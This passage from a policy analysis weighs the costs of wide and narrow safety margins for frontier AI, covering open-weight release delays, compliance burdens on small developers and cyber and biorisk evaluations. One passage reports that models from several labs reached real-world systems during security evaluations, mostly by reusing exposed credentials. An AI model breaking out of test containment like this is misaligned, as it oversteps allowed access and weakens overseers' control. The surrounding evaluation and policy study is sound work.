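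In practice, users would respond in different ways. Suppose 20% move to the closed model and pay an extra $50 million. Another 50% keep using an older open model and lose an improvement they value at a fifth of their spending, or $5 million. The other 30% find an equally good open model from a rival and lose nothing. The total loss is $55 million, about 22% of the first figure.

These shares are invented, but they show which assumptions matter. If rival developers also held back, and the last 30% had to pay closed prices as well, the total would rise to $130 million. If the developer sold hosted access at the open price during the delay, and this satisfied 90% of each group, the total would fall to $5.5 million. Most of the remaining users would need privacy or want to modify the model, and a price gap is a poor measure of what they lose.

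Withholding the model permanently would cost $110 million, only twice as much as delaying it, assuming steady use for a year before a better open model replaced it. Models age quickly, so the first months make up a large part of their value, and a late release does not make up for losing them.

### If one developer withholds, do users take another's model?

The 30% who lose nothing in the example illustrate a common argument against withholding, which is that someone else will release a similar model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, and Epoch AI later estimated six to seven months. If a developer withheld an open model that matched the closed frontier and its rivals carried on as before, one of them would probably release an equivalent within about four to seven months.

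There is good evidence that users do switch. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs treated this as a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

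If they are right about the years, an American developer that delays a model by six months could lose some customers for much longer, because those customers will have built their products on a rival's model in the meantime. The report does not establish that safety margins caused the shift. These companies might have chosen the Chinese models for their price even if American developers had released more models of their own.

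Attackers can also use substitutes. If a lawful user can download an equivalent model, so can a criminal, and withholding then prevents little misuse but also does little harm to lawful users. A critic therefore can't easily argue both that withholding is futile because substitutes exist and that it seriously harms users. Both claims can hold only if lawful users find it harder to switch than attackers do, which may be true of some. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A contractor that obeyed such a ban couldn't switch to a Chinese model while an American release was delayed, but a criminal could.

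The argument also assumes that some developer will keep releasing open weights, which was a safer assumption in 2025 than it is now. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, announced in October 2026 that it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Since then, Alibaba has closed its flagship model and DeepSeek has at least drafted conditions for releasing its own. If every leading open developer waited an extra six months, open models' lag in cyber ability would grow from 4–7 months to 10–13 months. Neither users nor attackers would then have an equivalent model to turn to, so the restriction would do more harm but also provide more protection.

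### What waiting can achieve

The main argument for accepting some over-inclusion with open weights is that a developer can release weights after a delay but cannot take them back once they are released. This holds even when the model is probably harmless.

The case for delaying a release depends on whether anyone will learn something in the meantime. OpenAI's tests gave a usable answer about gpt-oss within weeks. In biology, testing may never give one. Anthropic was still uncertain about Claude Opus 4 nine months after releasing it, but it could keep selling the model behind filters. An open-weight developer waiting for the same answer would have had nothing to release, and the delay could have become permanent.

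Waiting can also help because, as Thinking Machines Lab points out, a model too risky to open today may become less risky as defences improve. In cybersecurity, the defence is often a software patch. When Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws, the companies with early access could start fixing them before anyone could download a model as capable. The existing lag of open models already gives defenders about four to seven months to do this. Each further month probably helps less, since the most important systems tend to be patched first.

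Some defenders would rather have the weights. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. Patches for a popular browser don't protect a hospital's twenty-year-old database, and the hospital's staff may be unable to send the database's code to an outside company. If the weights are delayed, the staff are less able to find the database's flaws themselves.

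AI Frontiers objects to precaution on principle, arguing that developers should be free to release powerful open models unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Part of its case in August 2025 was that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That is no longer true in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has since confirmed that GPT-6 Astra reached its Critical level. The objection is still strong for models well behind the frontier. AI Frontiers would also accept outside evaluation before release and a documented decision, which is close to what DeepSeek proposed for L2.

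### Staged release

A developer can recover part of the lost value by opening access gradually. Thinking Machines Lab suggests monitored access through an API, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The developer has to move through the stages quickly, because what defenders learn from a model is of little use once attackers have a better one.

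How much value comes back depends on what the user wanted the weights for.

| Use | What staged access recovers | What still has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap everyday use | Almost everything, if the price stays low | Competition between hosting companies |
| Custom versions | Fine-tuning that the developer permits | Deeper changes, and versions others can share |
| Safety research | Tests of behaviour | Study of the model's internal workings |
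| Private local use | Almost nothing | The model itself |

The loss from a staged release therefore looks small in terms of the price gap but large in terms of privacy. Staged release also has an inherent tension, as Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges, because defenders need capable models to prepare, but each group that gains access adds more people who could misuse them.

### Removing the ability before release

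If a developer could remove only a model's dangerous ability, it could publish the weights with the other abilities intact. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement-learning exercises while keeping general coding. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026.

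On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and a similar version without the removal scored 90.5%, so K3.1 Pro failed twice as many tasks. It still outperformed its predecessor, which means the removal held back only some of the new model's progress in hacking. That may be enough for a developer that aims not to push the frontier forward, but it would not bring a model far over a fixed red line back under it.

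Alibaba also removed training data from Qwen4-Max to limit its use in cyberattacks, while aiming to preserve its defensive functions, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026). Alibaba still kept the weights closed. 观察者网 reports that Tencent also announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of its advanced models because of the risks of open release. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

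Removing a capability can also be over-inclusive. A security team looking for flaws in its own software needs much the same skills as an attacker, so Moonshot's 9.5-point reduction made the model less useful to defenders as well as criminals. The reduction affects every user, whereas a filter on a hosted service can exempt people the company has vetted.

Removing training data does not always remove ability. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. After OpenAI trained both to stop refusing, they performed about equally well in biology. Halving the data may have been too little, and Moonshot's larger cut had a measurable effect.

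Moonshot's 81.0% was also measured before any attempt to restore the missing material. The gpt-oss results don't settle how easy that would be. Fine-tuning barely raised that model's hacking score, but it had not had cyber data removed in a similar way, so there was less to restore. To find out whether removal can justify a narrower margin, a developer would have to fine-tune the filtered model on the missing material and compare it with the unfiltered one.

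## Do wide margins favour large developers over small ones?

Wide margins probably hurt small developers more than large ones, but exemptions based on company size remove most of this effect under current US laws. These exemptions remove much less of it in the European Union, and a trigger based only on capability would reach smaller and smaller firms as training gets cheaper. Rules for frontier AI are too new to have produced much evidence on competition, so most of the available numbers are about other laws.

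### How a margin can tilt competition

Compliance costs depend little on how well a model sells. The Future Society's estimate implies that evaluation and paperwork cost about €1 million for a model at 10²⁵ operations. That would be 20% of revenue for a model that earns €5 million and 0.2% for one that earns €500 million.

Even a narrow margin covers the leading developers' flagship models, since these are the most likely to cross the red line. A wider margin adds less capable models, many of them from developers that cannot afford to compete at the frontier. The leading developers also have smaller models in that range, but they already have the staff and safety framework to comply.

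Investors may also avoid a developer because they cannot tell whether a rule will apply to it. A six-month delay is an inconvenience for a company that sells ten other models, but it could bankrupt a start-up with nine months of cash. A wide margin need not create this uncertainty. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that developers can usually tell which side of a compute threshold they are on. A "cannot rule out" standard is worse for investors because nobody can predict the outcome before the model exists.

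Some developers may deliberately stay below the trigger. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper by one of the smaller AI companies, warns that compute thresholds encourage developers to game the number instead of reducing risk. If a challenger stays below the trigger to avoid the duties, the companies above it face a weaker competitor.

Finally, large developers help write the rules and tests, and they can benefit from this without acting in bad faith. A company asked to describe good practice will naturally describe what it already does. A rule based on that answer costs the company almost nothing extra, while its rivals have to pay the full cost of complying.

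### The case that safety rules protect incumbents

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument, against Anthropic's proposed federal framework. The framework would cover models above 10²⁵ operations if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to undergo outside evaluation and report regularly. Courts could fine them in proportion to revenue, pause future releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

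Provos accepts that this spares small laboratories, but sees the exemption as part of the problem. A start-up can experiment freely below the threshold, then becomes subject to the rules just as it becomes a serious competitor. A laboratory can meet the spending test before it has any revenue. Anthropic already pays for evaluators, lawyers and safety teams, so a law that requires them gives it an advantage over competitors that don't yet have them.

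Provos compares Anthropic's Fable 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with the open-weight GLM 5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which costs $1.40 and $4.40. Fable 5 is seven to eleven times as expensive, so any rule that delayed cheap substitutes would help Anthropic keep its price. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big US laboratories are warning of danger just as Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

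Regulatory capture has a precedent in US aviation. According to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk airline in 40 years because of the airlines' influence over the board.

The argument is much stronger for duties that can delay or block a release than for those that only add compliance costs. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research will not fail because of a €1 million compliance bill, about 0.1% of that spending, but a delayed or blocked release could do it serious damage. The airline board could keep a company out of the market altogether, whereas the California and New York laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own procedures. So the airline precedent fits the court-ordered pauses in Anthropic's framework better than it fits the laws now in force.

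Provos also concedes that the developers of GLM and Kimi may fall below the financial floors. If so, the framework would not initially protect Anthropic from its cheapest rivals, and that part of the argument depends on Anthropic's proposal to replace the compute threshold with a capability test as training gets cheaper. Provos's own open-source software uses models from several developers for security work, which gives Provos some stake in keeping open models available.

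The concern that large developers will write the rules is harder to dismiss. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that it left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The White House has since said that six companies will hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due in January (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). If the companies that signed also draft those standards, their existing practice could become the baseline for every developer.

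### Which developers are exempt

The usual answer to the incumbent-protection argument is that the rules don't apply to small developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the newest federal proposal, sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says it focuses on a "handful of companies".

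| Rule | Compute floor | Company size for the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk rules | 10²⁵ | No floor |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), large tier | 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
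| FRONTIER Act (proposed), very large tier | 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research |

The FRONTIER Act would put more of the burden on incumbents. Large developers would need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. Only very large ones would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The assessors would have to show they were independent of the AI industry, which partly addresses the worry about incumbents controlling the tests.

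The bill is a long way from becoming law. The House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven other AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

New York also exempts universities engaged in academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law counts affiliates' revenue together, so a company cannot get under the revenue floor by splitting itself up.

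### Who falls between exempt and large

Three hypothetical companies illustrate where the exemptions stop applying. A new laboratory spends $1.2 billion a year but earns $10 million. An open-weight laboratory spends $300 million and earns $100 million. Each trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A third company earns $20 million by fine-tuning an open model trained with that much compute, using 1% of the original training compute.

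| Rule | New laboratory | Open-weight laboratory | Fine-tuning company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Full duties | Full duties | Probably exempt |
| California and New York | Short notices, incident reports | Short notices, incident reports | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency and incident reports | Transparency and incident reports | Unclear |
| Anthropic's proposal | Full duties | Exempt | Exempt |

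How the law treats the new laboratory depends on whether it measures revenue or spending. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to ML Strategies, a government-relations consultancy. That version would have covered the laboratory, but the final $500 million revenue test exempts it from the main duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would become a large developer once its revenue over three years passed $50 million, or about $17 million a year, which is one-thirtieth of the state laws' revenue floor. Anthropic's proposal would cover it even before it had any sales.

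The open-weight laboratory would have to meet the full set of systemic-risk duties in the EU, although the Code of Practice allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies. In the United States it would only have to produce a few documents. However, it has spent $900 million over three years, and another $100 million would put it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier, where the framework and audit requirements apply.

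The fine-tuning company has the least certainty. The FRONTIER Act counts compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so the modified model exceeds 10²⁶, but the bill does not make clear whether the company has "trained" a frontier model. New York's exclusion for companies that only build on other developers' models may not help, because changing a model's parameters is arguably more than building on it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a clearer rule of thumb, which is that a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

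Even the lowest tier can be expensive. Unlike New York's law, the FRONTIER Act would require risk assessments in every frontier developer's transparency report, and it would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Twenty days at the maximum for one violation would cost the fine-tuning company a year's revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have set a revenue threshold even for this tier.

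The argument that small developers are exempt therefore holds for the great majority of those in the United States, which never train a model using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations. It is weakest in the EU, where the compute threshold is lower and applies to companies of any size.

### What happened under data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of every size. Economists have closely studied its effect on small firms, and their results suggest what might happen without a size exemption.

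Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as sharply, so the missing apps included some that many people would have used. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the slower entry would eventually reduce the benefit to users by 32%.

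Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the apps in its first major purge of outdated and low-quality apps, which began at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which the law also covered, had no similar collapse, losing about 8% of its apps before the law took effect and 10% over the following quarters.

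The one-third figure therefore probably greatly overstates the law's effect. Janßen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 650 German developers what they had done themselves. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not include developers who had left the business, so it could understate the effect.

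The evidence on investment is better because it includes a comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, compared technology deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. After the law took effect, EU ventures closed 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%.

| Investor's location | Fall in number of EU deals | Fall in amount per deal |
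|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22.2% | 41.9% |
| Another EU country | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| Same country | 12.1% | 28.1% |

This pattern fits the idea that uncertainty deters investors. The law imposed the same duties on a venture whoever funded it, but distant investors probably knew less about how local regulators would behave. Jia, Jin and colleagues, in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, later found that US investors partly made up for this by investing alongside European lead investors. The comparison can't separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed European technology funding in mid-2018, and the data end in 2019.

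There is also evidence that customers moved towards big suppliers. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites in 2018 and recorded which outside companies supplied the sites' advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers and the market was 17% more concentrated, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher.

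Regulators issued few fines in 2018, so the rebound may mean that website owners stopped worrying about enforcement. It doesn't show that concentration would fade under a strictly enforced law.

These percentages should not be applied to AI developers, because the privacy law covered almost any business with customers and restricted how apps made money from advertising, whereas frontier rules cover a few dozen models and do not restrict how developers make money. The reactions of investors and customers are more likely to carry over. A hospital may still choose a large AI supplier over an exempt smaller one because it expects regulators to trust the large one.

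### Firms that stop growing

France illustrates a different problem that a size exemption can cause. French companies take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this jump to study how firms behave near a threshold.

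An unusually large number of French firms stay just below 50 employees, and fewer of these firms innovate than the general trend would predict. Firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also studied how firms responded when demand for their exports grew for reasons outside their control. Most firms innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past that threshold.

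Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the economy to estimate that the duties act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, which would cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from less innovation at firms that have reached a certain size, not from the few that stay just below 50 employees.

The French rule burdens larger firms and spares smaller ones, so it is not a moat in Provos's sense. But it discourages small firms from growing large, which could still protect incumbents. An AI developer with $480 million in revenue might face the same disincentive from SB 53's revenue floor, though probably a weak one, because $20 million of extra revenue is worth far more than the paperwork costs.

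Frontier AI developers also grow in larger steps. A French company can easily stop at 49 employees, whereas AI developers increase their training compute several times over from one generation to the next and may jump far past a threshold. Aghion and colleagues found that the French rules discouraged only incremental innovation. Firms with radical ideas went ahead because a big success made the extra duties worthwhile. If AI developers behave similarly, a threshold will mostly deter modest improvements near it, and a developer with a breakthrough will cross it.

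### Signs of avoidance in AI

AI developers that stay below a compute trigger because they train efficiently look the same as those deliberately avoiding it. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but it also supports lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to escape regulation. Its case suggests another disadvantage for weaker rivals. A less efficient developer needs more compute to reach the same capability, so a compute trigger can cover its model and miss a better one.

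Arnold and Bernardo think training compute is hard to fake, but they see a serious difficulty in distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The smaller model may perform almost as well with far less recorded compute. They suggest that a duty could apply to just one model in a family if applying it to the others would only duplicate paperwork, but that rules meant to prevent a particular harm may have to cover the model's derivatives too.

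Developers did not split by size over whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Meta refused in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and requirements that it said went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the whole code, and so did much smaller developers such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. The smaller developers' signatures are weak evidence that the code is cheap for them, because the safety chapter costs a signatory nothing until it has a systemic-risk model.

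Small firms can also lose when a large developer withholds a model from a market. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. European start-ups that wanted to build on the model lost access to it, although they had no regulatory duties for it. The dispute was mainly about data protection, so it illustrates how such losses happen but can't be used to estimate their size under a capability threshold.

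### When training gets cheaper

A threshold defined by capability reaches smaller companies over time. Suppose training a model to a certain capability costs $100 million in 2026. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and chip prices stay the same, the cost will be about $17 million in 2027, $2.8 million in 2028 and less than $500,000 in 2029. A compliance bill of €1 million would be more than a third of the training cost in 2028 and more than twice that cost in 2029.

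With a wider margin, small developers reach the trigger sooner. If a model at the trigger level takes a tenth of the compute needed at the red line, they will reach the trigger about 15 months before they could reach the red line. Many may never go further, and those that don't are false positives. Provos describes the effect as a perimeter that "expands by design".

Keeping a size exemption would protect these companies, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. The case for exempting small developers is stronger while frontier models are expensive to train, because few small developers can build anything dangerous. It is also stronger if the red line refers to marginal risk, because by the time a capability costs $500,000 to train, many other developers will probably have released it and one more model will add little risk.

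The FRONTIER Act would protect small developers by letting the regulator raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This would prevent officials from widening the margin without a new law, but it would also keep them from covering models below 10²⁶ operations if more efficient training made those models dangerous.

Arnold and Bernardo prefer thresholds that can move up or down, with a stated purpose that limits the regulator's discretion. They also propose exempting individual models, for instance after a model has been in use for months without materially contributing to a given risk. An automatic exemption would help a small developer more than one like the EU's, which requires the developer to gather evidence. But an exemption based on months of use comes too late for a developer that needs permission before release.

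## What does too narrow a margin cost?

A narrower margin would spare many of the developers and users described so far, but it would also let more dangerous models through. The expected cost is the product of two quantities:

expected cost of under-inclusion = chance of missing a dangerous model × harm that follows from the miss

The evidence on the first comes from tests of real models and has become fairly strong in cybersecurity, while the evidence on the second comes mostly from surveys and is much weaker. They are worth separating because a biologist can believe that tests badly understate what a model knows and still think that hardly any terrorist could use it.

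### How tests miss an ability

Testers can miss an ability by chance, because long tests are expensive and testers repeat them only a few times. A model that completes a simulated attack one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, while a criminal who uses the model for fifty attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

A developer may also keep improving a model after the test. When the UK AI Security Institute first tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference could easily be luck, but the newer version also solved a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. A rule that required only one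 test per named model would have left only the lower scores on record.

Testers sometimes learn what a model can do because a test goes wrong. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so these cases are better evidence of weak containment than of advanced hacking.

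Most experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. It also beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A rule-maker who relied on the experts' forecast would have acted at least five years late.

### How fast hacking ability has risen

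The AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since beaten the faster trend.

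Suppose a regulator had used the November estimate to set a margin that would last six months. Tasks at the red line would have been about 1.7 times as long as tasks at the trigger. At the February rate, models would have gone from the trigger to the red line in three and a half months.

The February estimate also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found models still improving at 50 million. The true task lengths were therefore probably longer, although the growth rate may have been similar.

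OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, and the institute concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

### The Zero Energy test

The largest recorded jump came in December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network to date. Unlike earlier networks, it had no planted weakness for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security professionals recommend. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building the network with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

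Both Astra models broke in without human help on every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a smaller but still large gain on a different test, which groups real systems by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%.

| Model | Zero Energy runs solved | Median time | Median cost | Irregular's challenges solved |
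|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | 34 of 226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | 86 of 226 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | – |

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore cautions that the result does not mean a user of the public version could break into a real company.

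For a capability threshold, however, the relevant score is the one without safeguards. The other two conditions are more of a problem, because a good security team might well notice an intruder who spends 15 hours inside its network, and nobody knows how much the extra access helped. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even so, the institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

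### What the jump means for a margin sized on the previous model

Suppose a regulator had set the red line at 35% on Irregular's test, with a 10-point margin that put the trigger at 25%. That margin would have looked cautious when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15%, but the next model scored 38%. OpenAI's models would have passed the red line without any of them first scoring inside the margin. A 20-point margin would have caught GPT-5.6 Sol, but also every other model that scored 15% or more.

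A jump like this does not always lead to a miss, because a developer that tests the new model before anyone uses it will see the 38% and can act on it. The margin matters when people start using a model before the tests are finished, when safeguards take months to build, or when a rule waives testing for models that seem similar to an older one. OpenAI had a timing problem in August, when it had to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

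The choice of test also affects how much warning a developer gets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy, as a far weaker model would have, and the result gave no sign that its successor would succeed every time. The institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, according to its chief executive. Irregular's test at least placed GPT-5.6 Sol partway up a scale. A developer with a graded test can see its models approaching a threshold, which may have fewer drawbacks than widening the margin around a pass-or-fail test.

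### What AI adds to the risk of an epidemic

The harm from a miss is harder to estimate. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then revised their estimates for scenarios in which AI had reached various capabilities. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the top team of virologists, which implies at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year.

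*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) instead models attacks by individuals or very small groups. It estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of those would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. In the main scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because the people who gain the ability are less likely on average to want to use it.

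Righetti estimates the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model estimated 6,000.

In a follow-up to the institute's survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts how the risk would change if a laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

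| Source | Assumed AI ability | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Matches top virologists | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | Coaches graduates in the laboratory and in planning | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Parry and colleagues | Makes novices five times as successful | 0.3% | 0.7% |

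The brackets show 90% ranges. The rows measure slightly different events. Righetti covers only deliberate attacks by a few people, while Parry and colleagues also include laboratory accidents and outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The central estimates are still fairly close, but they are not fully independent because Righetti drew on survey data that the institute had helped to collect.

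Individual forecasters disagreed far more than the medians suggest. In the follow-up survey, a quarter of respondents put the baseline risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

A later survey also gives reason to doubt the jump to 1.5%. AI had matched the virologists by April 2025, so if the experts had been right about its effect, later forecasts should have been close to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after that date, and their median was still 0.3%. Their panel included different people, and some may not have known about the result. A simpler explanation is that a hypothetical test score seems more alarming than a real one, because once a model achieves the score, people also see that no epidemic has followed.

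The harm from a miss also depends on society's other defences. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert in the 2025 study put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if developers kept frontier models closed and hard to jailbreak and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Regulators can't credit that whole reduction to rules for AI models, because DNA screening would lower the risk even if a dangerous model got through.

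### What models of cyberattacks estimate

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. They argue that the main obstacle for attackers is finding exceptionally powerful flaws in widely used software. In each survey round, they asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to find such flaws within three months. They told respondents to assume by default that the model had open weights and no safeguards.

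Halstead and Righetti's risk model implies an extra $1–10 billion in expected damage a year, and direct estimates put the risk at three to five times its current level. They describe these figures as order-of-magnitude guides. The median expert expected AI to reach this level of capability in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now think the dates look conservative.

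They also suggest that a developer setting a threshold should count expected costs over only about 6 to 12 months, because other developers will probably have released something similar by then, making later damage harder to attribute to the first release. For a rough estimate, suppose a narrower margin raises the chance of releasing such a model by 5 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. If the model causes $1–10 billion of damage a year for 6 to 12 months, the expected cost of the narrower margin is between $25 million and $500 million. This twentyfold range comes entirely from the damage estimate and the choice of period.

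Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covered nine kinds of attack, including ransomware against small companies. For each, they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage, and the increase was larger for a system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks they used.

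Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the rest, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. Where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the method is least reliable for the most capable models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

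### What attackers have done so far

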